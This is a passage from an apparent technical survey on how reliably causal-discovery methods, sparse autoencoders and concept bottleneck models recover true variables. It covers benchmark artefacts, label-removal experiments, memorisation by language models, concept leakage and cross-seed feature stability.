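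A public contest the following year overturned part of this result. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports that four of the new entries improved as they received more interventional data. One of the best was very simple. For every perturbed gene A, it takes the difference between another gene B's average activity with and without the perturbation, and it draws arrows from A to B for the largest differences. Its top thousand arrows for leukaemia cells had an average effect of 0.590, compared with 0.171 for sortnregress and 0.155 for GIES.

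So the interventional data did contain useful information that earlier algorithms had failed to extract. But the benchmark's score is based on almost the same comparison that this method makes. The method also can't identify the effects of genes that nobody has perturbed, or distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose ten genes form a chain. The true network has nine arrows, but suppressing any gene may affect all the later ones, so the method could draw as many as 45. The score doesn't penalise the extra 36 arrows as long as the effects are real, but they would seriously hinder a biologist trying to read the mechanism from the diagram.

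### Causal discovery in 2025 and 2026

Simple methods have stayed competitive on these data. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) combined a large pretrained model with one of the best contest entries. It reports that, for leukaemia cells and half of the interventional data, the combination had an average rank of 4.0, compared with 3.0 for a plain difference in means. *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026) notes that correlation-based methods matched or beat more advanced causal methods on both CausalBench and a newer benchmark with five datasets.

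Better reference networks would help, but they also have gaps. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) compares a learned network of 200 genes with a reference network of 504 arrows, taken from experiments that show where regulatory proteins attach to DNA. A protein can attach near a gene without changing its activity. It can also change a gene's activity through intermediaries without attaching near it, so a learned arrow may be correct even if the reference network lacks it.

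The newest approach trains a large neural network on many simulated causal systems so that it can produce a graph for a new dataset directly. One such model, *FoundCause* (2026), was also tested on pairs of real variables where the cause is known. Two older methods designed only for pairs had higher weighted accuracy than the new model, at 69.8% and 68.9%. Without the weighting, both older methods were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

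Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, ran a broader comparison on 1,200 simulated systems and some real tables. A thousand of the systems came from standard random generators, a hundred imitated real operational processes and a hundred used scientific formulas. No method was best everywhere, and success on the randomly generated systems didn't reliably carry over to the others or to the real tables. Pretrained models add a new difficulty, because their training data may have come from the same generators as the test. Any public benchmark can end up in the training data of later models, so Li and colleagues released only half of their systems at first. (None of this covers language models that guess a graph from the variables' names.)

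Learned networks are still useful as lists of hypotheses, especially when researchers can test them by perturbing the variables. But these results don't justify treating an arrow in a large learned network as an established cause, even when the diagram is easy to read.

### Recovering invented features

The equivalent test for a sparse autoencoder starts with an invented dictionary of features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial input was a sum of about 20 of these directions with random strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the truth. Nobody knows the true values of these settings for a real language model.

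The four designs tested differ mainly in how they keep the number of active entries low. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka is also trained to reconstruct the input from the first part of its dictionary alone, which tends to put general features first.

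Korznikov and colleagues checked whether an autoencoder had found a feature by looking for the dictionary entry with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They set 0.8 as the threshold for a good match, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

In the easier setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the inputs, which people would normally consider fairly good, but they recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200.

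In the harder setting, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to the uneven frequencies in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common. Someone reading these dictionaries could not tell that most of the rare features were missing.

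In principle, the true dictionary could have been recovered. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the spark is 101, and the uniqueness condition for 20 active features only requires it to exceed 40. The true dictionary is therefore the only exact sparse answer, and TopK nearly found it when all the features were equally common. But this guarantee covers only exact reconstruction, and the designs that failed left around 30% of the variance unexplained, which many wrong dictionaries can match. In the harder setting, fitting a common feature also reduces the training loss much more than fitting a rare one.

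### Partly random autoencoders

Researchers have to rely on indirect scores when they study real language models. Korznikov and colleagues tested those scores by deliberately spoiling the autoencoder. They used activity from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and dictionaries of 73,728 entries.

An autoencoder has two parts that matter here. The encoder determines when each feature fires, and the decoder holds the directions that the features add to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped versions:

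- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change, but its encoder learns normally.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions. They can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The Frozen Encoder responds to random patterns in the activity. It learns only its firing thresholds and its decoder.

The interpretability score came from the usual procedure, in which a language model uses a feature's description to predict where the feature will activate. Half of the 100 test passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.50. The probing test checks whether a single feature can sort texts by a property such as sentiment or topic. The editing test checks whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

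The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 for interpretability. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). The other results for the BatchTopK design were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

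The paper's main comparison uses the best-scoring random baseline for each measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, while the 0.73 for editing and the interpretability score come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. No single random baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure.

There is also a good objection to the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is that a similarity of 0.8 leaves plenty of room to learn. An entry **d** at the limit can be written as

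$$\mathbf d = 0.8\,\mathbf r + 0.6\,\mathbf u$$

where **r** is its random starting direction and training can choose **u** freely from all the directions at right angles to **r**. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. If training points **u** at a real feature, the entry will have a similarity of about 0.6 with it, nearly thirty times the typical chance value. That is a substantial amount of learning.

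Korznikov and colleagues reply that the probability of a given real feature lying within the permitted distance of any starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This shows that the entries can't line up closely with the real features, but an entry with a similarity of 0.6 could still be useful for finding or editing one. Their stronger reply is an experiment that raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even at that limit, the learned part of an entry can reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a real feature, so the experiment only weakens the objection.

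Another problem is that both versions with a restricted decoder have a freely trained encoder. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the interpretability and probing tests depend on that. Good scores on both tests are therefore not very surprising, even if the decoder's directions are random.

The Frozen Encoder is a better test of chance, and it did clearly worse. It still scored 0.64 for probing, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.72 for full training, and roughly 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. With tens of thousands of random patterns to choose from, some will correlate with a concept such as sentiment by luck.

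Across two layers of Gemma and one layer of another model, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so training does achieve something. The experiment still gives reason not to treat a good score as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of autoencoders in general.

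### Better reconstruction, worse features

The features in the invented dictionary were unrelated to each other, which is an obvious objection to it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and more realistic simulation, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together. About two thirds of all the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and features at the same level, such as "dog" and "bird", cannot be active together.

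The autoencoders in this test had only 4,096 entries, because dictionaries for real language models are probably also too small to hold every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the directions by their average similarity to the true features. They scored the firing by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

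A dog feature with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.54, for instance, has an F1 of 0.68.

Matching Pursuit chooses entries one at a time, each to explain as much as possible of what remains. It had the best reconstruction, but its features were poor on both scores. Matryoshka had the best features despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its features got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

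Even Matryoshka reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activity therefore contained the information in an easily readable form, but the autoencoders did not fully separate it.

The ranking of designs is less settled than this suggests. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, using the settings from their own simulation. TopK came first and Matryoshka last on both reconstruction and recovery. So reconstruction and recovery sometimes improve together, and a design's rank can depend on how it is trained and scored.

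### Are the benchmarks reliable?

Most comparisons of sparse autoencoders on real models use the SAEBench test suite. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six SAEBench tests by repeating them on the same autoencoder, following their scores during training, and comparing them with the truth on SynthSAEBench.

Two of the tests failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin ran this test on a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher. When the test switched off 500 features instead of the usual ten, its scores correlated at −0.64 with the true quality of the dictionary, so better autoencoders tended to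 score worse.

The other test that failed was Targeted Probe Perturbation, which switches off the features tied to one category and checks that classifiers for related categories still work. At the usual setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality. With 500 features switched off, scores on both tests fell during training, as if training made the autoencoder worse.

Probing did much better. For concepts that the autoencoder had room to represent at least partly, probing scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the dictionary's true quality. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and its scores varied by only about 0.2% between repeats. But probing tasks can be too easy. On one, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although the average similarity between their dictionary entries and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

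Small differences are harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three repeats, so an improvement found in a single run would have been mostly luck.

The comparison with the truth could not check the interpretability score or the editing test. Artificial features have no meaning in English, so a language model can't describe them, and there is no real model whose answers the experimenter could edit. The interpretability score, which people cite most often as evidence that features have meanings, was repeatable, varying by about 0.5%, but repeatability doesn't show that the score is accurate.

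### How far the simulations resemble real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their simulation as a minimum standard. In it, every feature is a fixed direction and activity is a sum of these directions, as sparse autoencoders are designed to handle. They argue that a design that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real language model. The simulation also reproduces several patterns from real models, including Matryoshka's good probing scores despite poor reconstruction, and the advantage of classifiers trained with the right answers.

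A simulation that reproduces these patterns is encouraging, but it could still be wrong about how language models represent concepts. For example, some features may not be single directions. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are related or how much they overlap, so the designers of a simulation have to guess. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that there may be "unknown unknowns" they haven't thought to include.

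A simulation can also be too hard. The test Korznikov and colleagues used is unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. The autoencoders they trained on Gemma used one entry for every 14 dimensions, and SynthSAEBench has about one active feature for every 23. They argue that a more realistic version of their test would only be more difficult, but these figures suggest it could be less crowded. Their recovery rate of 7–9% is good evidence that decent reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but it isn't an estimate of how many features real autoencoders recover.

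Research on causal graphs had the same problem several years earlier. Squared error and reconstruction error measure how well a model fits, but many wrong structures can fit well. In both fields, a crude baseline showed that the usual tests were weak. For causal graphs the baseline was sorting by variance, and for autoencoders it was partly random dictionaries. Both fields have also had to use indirect scores on real data, and the ranking of methods changes when the data or the scoring changes.

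The simulations erred in opposite directions, though. Those for causal graphs contained an accidental clue that made algorithms look better than they were, while those for autoencoders made them look worse than the standard scores on real models did. The two fields also differ in what an experiment can settle. A biologist who doubts that one gene affects another can suppress the first and measure the second. Switching off an autoencoder's feature shows how it affects the language model, but not whether the feature is a natural unit or an arbitrary mixture of several.

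## Experiments that remove, shuffle or rederive the labels

Most of the algorithms in those tests ignore the variables' names, so renaming a gene wouldn't change any of the arrows in the graph. Many newer methods pass the names to a language model, which uses its general knowledge to help draw the graph. Wentworth's point that labels have no effect still holds for the finished network, but in these methods the labels help to build it. Researchers can measure how much the labels contribute by removing them.

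### Causal graphs without their names

One such method is MosaCD, which Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*. It first uses independence tests to find which variables are linked. For each link, it then gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, the two variables' names, their descriptions and the relevant test results, and asks which one is the cause. Language models tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so MosaCD repeats the question with the answers in both orders and keeps a direction only if it gets a majority in each order. It drops directions that contradict the tests or would create a loop, works out which other directions follow from the rest, and uses the model's votes to settle any that remain.

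Variable names help here because the data often can't determine an arrow's direction, but anyone who knows that two of the variables are smoking and lung cancer can tell which way the arrow between them points. Across 13 benchmark networks, about 5% of the starting directions that MosaCD took from the language model were wrong, compared with 27% for the standard algorithm, PC, which gets its starting directions from colliders.

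Lyu and colleagues then replaced the variables' real names with the names of animals, colours or atoms, assigned without regard to the graph. They did this for three networks: Asia (8 variables about lung disease), Insurance (27 about car insurance) and Hepar2 (70 about liver disease). They gave the same aliases to seven other methods that use a language model. The table shows F1 scores for the arrows before and after the change.

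| Method | Asia | Insurance | Hepar2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MosaCD | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.36 |
| Causal Disco | 0.86 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.92 → 0.25 |
| Vashishtha | 0.93 → 0.54 | 0.77 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.25 |
| ILS-CSL | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.76 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| SCP | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| LLM-CD | 0.94 → 0.62 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.16 |
| Jiralerspong | 0.46 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.05 | 0.16 → 0.05 |
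| Whole graph from one prompt | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| MosaCD without a language model | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

With aliases, MosaCD did almost exactly as well as its version without a language model, so its whole advantage on these networks came from the names. Several other methods did much worse than that version. Vashishtha, for example, scored 0.30 on Insurance, where statistics alone scored 0.65. This is probably because these methods act on the language model's answers even when it has no basis for them. A model that has to answer whether "otter" causes "heron" will often guess, and MosaCD's double questioning catches many of these guesses. In a separate run on Insurance with uninformative names, the language model gave MosaCD fewer correct directions, but the number of wrong ones stayed small.

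On the Asia network, MosaCD's score fell from 0.93 to 0.81 when 40% of the names were uninformative, and to 0.67 when all of them were. Removing the descriptions had much less effect than removing the names. The score stayed the same on 8 of the 13 networks and fell by at most 0.07 on the others.

### Knowledge or memory

There are two possible explanations for these results. The language model may be using general knowledge, such as the fact that smoking causes lung cancer, which would also help with a new problem. Or it may be reproducing a memorised answer, since the Asia network has been a textbook example for decades. Animal names remove the words that both depend on, so the table can't show which one the model was using. Lyu and colleagues don't attribute the fall to memorisation.

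There is good evidence that language models have memorised some of these networks. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the title of a network and a list of its variables, and asked for the arrows. It scored a perfect 1.00 on three small, famous networks, including Asia, and between 0.36 and 0.49 on three larger ones. It could also list all 37 variables of a patient-monitoring network called Alarm from the title alone, which would be hard to do by reasoning.

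They repeated the test on four graphs from recent scientific papers, and GPT-4 scored 0.00 on all four. That seems too low to reflect what the model could infer. A different way of questioning a language model, also without any data, scored 0.54 on one of these graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, and 0.93 on the Asia graph. The gap could arise because the model had memorized Asia or because the Alzheimer's graph is harder. Five experts drew the Alzheimer's graph separately and disagreed a good deal, and the final version keeps every arrow that at least two of them drew.

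Names still helped on these newer graphs. MosaCD scored 0.73 on the Alzheimer's graph, compared with 0.53 for the best method of its kind without a language model, and led by 0.33 and 0.11 on two Covid-19 graphs. Lyu and colleagues describe all three as newer than GPT-4o mini's training data. That is doubtful for the Covid graphs, because they appeared in a preprint in February 2022 and OpenAI says the model's training data ends in October 2023. A network of 211 variables about river flow is a better test, because it is based on a dataset published in 2026. MosaCD scored 0.40 there, and the best method without names scored 0.25. The model can't have memorised that dataset, so at least some of the benefit must come from general knowledge.

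### Disguises that keep the meaning

Another way to separate the explanations is to change the labels' wording but keep their meaning. Kitson and Constantinou (2026) did this for 26 networks in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*. For instance, they renamed the Asia network's variable "asia", which records whether a patient has visited the region, to "endemic_travel". They then combined graphs proposed by three inexpensive language models with graphs learned from data, giving each source equal weight.

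The data-based algorithms and the language models made different mistakes. The algorithms found 80% of the true links, and the language models found 60%. But when the language models found a link, they got its direction right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the algorithms. Combining the two gave an average F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the algorithms alone and 0.57 for the language models alone.

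The disguise worked only partly. Given the disguised variables, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, identified several of the networks. It identified Alarm from the number of variables and the groups related to breathing and heart rate. For the best-known networks, it even matched the aliases to the original names.

Kitson and Constantinou had Claude score how recognisable each network was, and found almost no correlation between these scores and the improvement from combining the two sources (0.14 or 0.18, depending on how detailed the prompt was). This is only limited evidence against memorisation, because they measured improvement over the better of the two sources. A language model that had memorised a network would do well by itself, leaving little room for improvement.

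Their figures allow a more direct check of whether recognising a network helped. Shown only the disguised names, Claude rated 11 of the networks at least 7 out of 10 for recognisability. The language models alone had an average F1 of 0.53 on those 11 and 0.60 on the other 15. They scored only 0.40 on a protein network called Sachs, which Claude had rated 9. So recognising a network doesn't seem to have helped much, although the recognisable ones were also larger on average, which makes them harder. The model that wrote the aliases and descriptions had also seen the true networks, so its text may still contain hints.

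*DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment by the company that makes the tool. GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from the names and descriptions, then revises the draft in response to statistical tests on the data. The researchers found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. It couldn't complete sentences from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, or identify those papers from the variables.

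In one test, KaPatel and colleagues used a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables. When they removed the descriptions and left only neutral names such as X₁, the F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. They take this as strong evidence against memorisation, because the published graph also uses those names. But the plant is a well-known example in engineering, and a model that had memorised its layout in terms such as "reactor temperature" would also have failed without those terms.

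Their other test is more convincing. For data from weather stations and computer systems, they used neutral names and heavily reworded the descriptions while keeping their meaning. The score for the weather data was 0.79, slightly above the original 0.75. On the computer data it reached 0.88, though it fell from 0.61 to 0.49 in one case and from 0.42 to 0.33 in another. We would expect these results if the model mostly used the meaning of the descriptions. But some of the reference graphs came from experts, and a high score on those shows that the model agrees with the experts, who may be wrong.

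### Equations without their names

Memory seems to matter more in the search for equations. In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, Qwen3-32B, to find the equations behind 63 simulated systems, many of them from a well-known textbook. The model proposed equations over 100 rounds, and after each round it was given the fit of the best one. With the original names, it recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly. When the researchers replaced all the names with labels such as x₀ and removed any terminology from the field, it recovered 2.

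They interpret the difference as recall, but part of it could also be legitimate knowledge, because a name can tell a physicist which formula to try. For example, a pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle. For angles up to half a radian (about 29 degrees), sin *x* differs from *x* − *x*³/6 by less than 0.0003, so slightly noisy data from small swings would fit both formulas. A physicist who knew the data came from a pendulum would choose the sine.

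Better data can also help identify the right equation. In Abhyankar and colleagues' main method, the language model suggests only which operations to allow, such as sines or products, and an ordinary search program fits the equations. The method then simulates the system from starting points where the candidate equations' predictions differ most. With the same language model and anonymous variables, it found the right form for 69% of the equations, ignoring the values of the constants. In a test on 30 systems, replacing the language model with a trial-and-error procedure reduced the number recovered only from 26 to 23. Variable names are therefore most useful when nobody can collect more data.

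A learned graph that looks sensible is harder to trust when a language model has used the variable names to choose the arrows, because the arrows will tend to fit the names whether or not they are right. In Kitson and Constantinou's experiment, only 7% of the language models' false arrows were true arrows reversed. Another 31% skipped over an intermediate variable, and 30% joined two effects of a common cause. Mistakes like these look plausible, so a reader who checks the graph against common sense will probably miss them.

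### What a concept's score can hide

In concept bottleneck models, the main reason a variable's name may be inaccurate is leakage, which means the variable carries information its name doesn't cover. Suppose a classifier must label handwritten digits as even or odd using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". If each concept is a strict yes or no, the classifier can get every 4 and 5 right but can do no better than chance on the other eight digits. With all ten digits equally common, its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

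Now suppose the concepts are probabilities. A 0 is neither a 4 nor a 5, but the model might give it a 0.02 probability of being a 4 and a 0.01 probability of being a 5. Suppose the probability of 4 is also higher for 2, 8 and 9, while the probability of 5 is higher for 1, 3, 6 and 7. The rule "even if the probability of 4 is higher" is then right for eight digits out of ten, so accuracy rises to 80%. Someone inspecting the concepts for an image of a 2 would see two probabilities close to zero, both correct, and would not understand how the model classified it as even.

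One can measure this concept-to-task leakage in bits. Let *y* be the right answer, *c* the true values of the concepts and *ĉ* the model's scores for them. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}$$

In the example, *H*(*y*) is 1 bit. The true concepts determine the answer for a fifth of the digits, so *I*(*c*; *y*) is 0.2 bits. The model's scores determine it for the same fifth and give three-to-one odds for the rest, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty for each of those digits, so *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.81, or 0.35 bits. The leakage is the difference, 0.15 bits, which is enough to halve the number of errors.

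Using yes-or-no values, as in a "hard" concept model, closes this channel but often lowers accuracy, because the probabilities also carry legitimate information about how sure the model is. The drops were small in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), where switching from probabilities to hard concepts lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% for bird species and from 39.3% to 38.0% for small photographs in 100 categories.

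### Shuffled concepts

A blunter test for leakage shuffles the concept labels before training, so that they no longer describe the right images. The accuracy of a model that decides by its concepts should then fall to chance. In the November 2026 version of this test, this happened to models with hard concepts, but "label-free" models stayed almost as accurate as before.

Label-free models are the most automated kind of concept bottleneck. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits a picture, replaces human annotators. Park notes that the labels are only as reliable as CLIP, which may not detect what is in a given image. The final layer usually uses continuous scores. Park used a list of 892 concepts for the photographs in 100 categories, and that many continuous scores can carry a lot of information about an image regardless of what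 the concepts are called. This is probably also why partly random autoencoders did fairly well on some tests.

This is one of the clearest results against relying on names for interpretability at scale. A label-free model can display hundreds of sensible English names, but its accuracy is almost no evidence of whether those names are right.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Models trained on human annotations have a milder form of the problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied the bird photographs used in most research on these models. They found that Koh and colleagues' species-wide labels agree with the original annotations for each photograph only 82% of the time. Some disagreements are annotators' mistakes. In others, the species usually has the feature but the photograph doesn't show it.

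Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original annotations alone. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, while concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The annotated features may support higher accuracy than 37.5%, because only one person annotated each photograph and a model may detect degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

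Some of a concept embedding model's accuracy comes from information that bypasses its concept scores. This popular variant of the concept bottleneck model represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, and uses the list to choose the species. Its accuracy was 76.9%, while a simple classifier that saw only the scores reached 69.7%. When Saralajew and colleagues trained both on the annotations for individual photographs, the gap grew from 7.2 points to 15. For the original type of concept bottleneck model, the gap was 3.6 points in the first comparison and 1 point in the second.

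More of it is inside the scores. To trace it, Saralajew and colleagues built models that compute each concept from a small square of the image, and measured how well the concept scores alone could identify the species:

| What each concept can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the bird | 95.8% | 72% |
| A square 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
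| A square 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| A square 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

With the 33-pixel squares, the scores identified the species about as well as the human annotations did. So a good part of the extra accuracy apparently came from letting a concept such as "brown wing" depend on the rest of the bird. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, since smaller squares also make some concepts harder to recognise and the networks may differ in other ways. Training the concepts and the species together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but it made the variables match their named concepts less well, lowering concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

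Even in the models with small squares, concept scores often peaked in the wrong place. With species-wide labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the right part only 18% of the time. The head is usually the best clue to the species, and the species determines every label, so the model could learn to predict "brown wing" from the head. Training on annotations for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46%.

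Blurring the part of the bird relevant to a concept confirmed the problem. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the effect of blurring a random area, but it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

Hard concepts don't solve this, because a model can still recognise the species first and then fill in its usual features. The resulting yes-or-no labels are accurate by the standard score and have no decimals in which to hide extra information, but they encode the species instead of describing the photograph.

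### Correcting a concept

Developers often defend concept bottleneck models as practical because a user can improve the answer by correcting a wrong concept. Park's own model groups concepts that tend to occur together, so correcting one also updates the others. On the bird photographs, correcting five concepts raised its species accuracy from 72% to 96.9%, while an ordinary hard model reached 76.8% after the same number of corrections.

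In this experiment the "user" was a program that supplied the species-wide labels as corrections. A person looking at the photograph would disagree with about 18% of those labels. If the disagreements were independent, the person would agree with all five corrections less than half the time. Each label also helps to identify the species, so the corrections revealed part of the answer. The experiment shows that the model combines corrections well, but real users would probably help less than it suggests.

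Espinosa Zarlenga makes a serious case, which Saralajew and colleagues summarise and accept, for tolerating some leakage. Lists of concepts are often incomplete, and a model that sticks strictly to an incomplete list can't be accurate, as the digit classifier with two concepts shows. Such a model may also respond poorly to corrections. On this view, some leakage is necessary, but it should stay in its proper place in the model.

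If a model had an openly unnamed part, and its named concepts responded only to what their names describe, users could tell what they can and can't check. The bird models don't separate the two this way, because their extra information sits inside the named scores or in lists of numbers attached to them. Saralajew and colleagues want developers to identify every source of extra accuracy before crediting the concepts, but they don't want every source removed.

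### Working out a name afterwards

Claude's success at matching aliases to original names shows that names can sometimes be recovered, but the task was much easier because the aliases still had their everyday meanings and the networks were famous. Naming a variable that never had a name is harder.

Park's model contains variables of this kind. Each photograph belongs, with some probability, to one of several hidden classes that nobody defines in advance. In Park's example, people who wear earrings are more likely to wear necklaces, though neither causes the other. A hidden class of people would explain this, and it is called "dressed-up" because that is what its members have in common.

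In the bird model, one hidden class contains birds that are black all over. Brewer's blackbirds appear in 56% of its photographs and rusty blackbirds in 8%, so someone who named the class after its most common members would call it "blackbirds". But it also contains an American crow, a cowbird and a groove-billed ani, and the birds come from three families. Park could see that they share a colour because the class is tied to named concepts such as wing colour and belly colour, and because anyone can look at the photographs.

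The animal aliases removed that kind of help. GPT-4o mini still received the results of the independence tests, which describe part of the network's structure, but MosaCD did no better than it would have without a language model. This suggests that the structure alone gave the model very little useful information, but it isn't a direct test of whether names can be recovered from structure, because nobody asked the model to guess what the variables were.

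## Whether repeated training finds the same variables

A learned variable may be an accident of one training run, so it makes sense to check for this before putting much effort into naming it. Researchers train the model again and look for the same variable. They may change only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting point, or they may change the data or the number of variables. Two runs can list the same variables in a different order, so researchers have to match the variables across runs before counting how many recur.

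### Matching variables between runs

Suppose two dictionaries, A and B, have four features each. The table gives the cosine similarity between every feature in A and every feature in B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A program looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and so on. Two of the four features recur at a cut-off of 0.7, three at 0.5, and one at 0.9. The pairing rule can also change the count. If the program instead pairs each feature in A with its nearest neighbour in B, it pairs both A2 and A3 with B2, and three features recur at 0.7.

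Most studies of sparse autoencoders count two directions as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This standard is loose, but far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activity, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would almost always have a similarity below 0.2.

### Features that appear in only one dictionary

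In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both saw the same data in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder pattern and decoder direction both matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead made almost no difference.

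They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. Even with nine autoencoders to compare, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the others. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Agreement between training runs depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement with TopK than with the older ReLU design, which penalises the sum of the features' activation strengths. This probably explains why earlier results were more reassuring. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used the ReLU design on GPT-2 and found that 94% of features had a close match in another dictionary of the same size.

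The training objective affects how much the features vary between seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) also found that ordinary ReLU autoencoders learned similar features from different seeds. But when they trained autoencoders to preserve GPT-2's predictions instead of its internal activity, the features differed a lot between seeds. Many different sets of features could apparently support the same predictions. The features became similar again when the autoencoders also had to preserve the activity of GPT-2's later layers.

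### Stable features and stable subspaces

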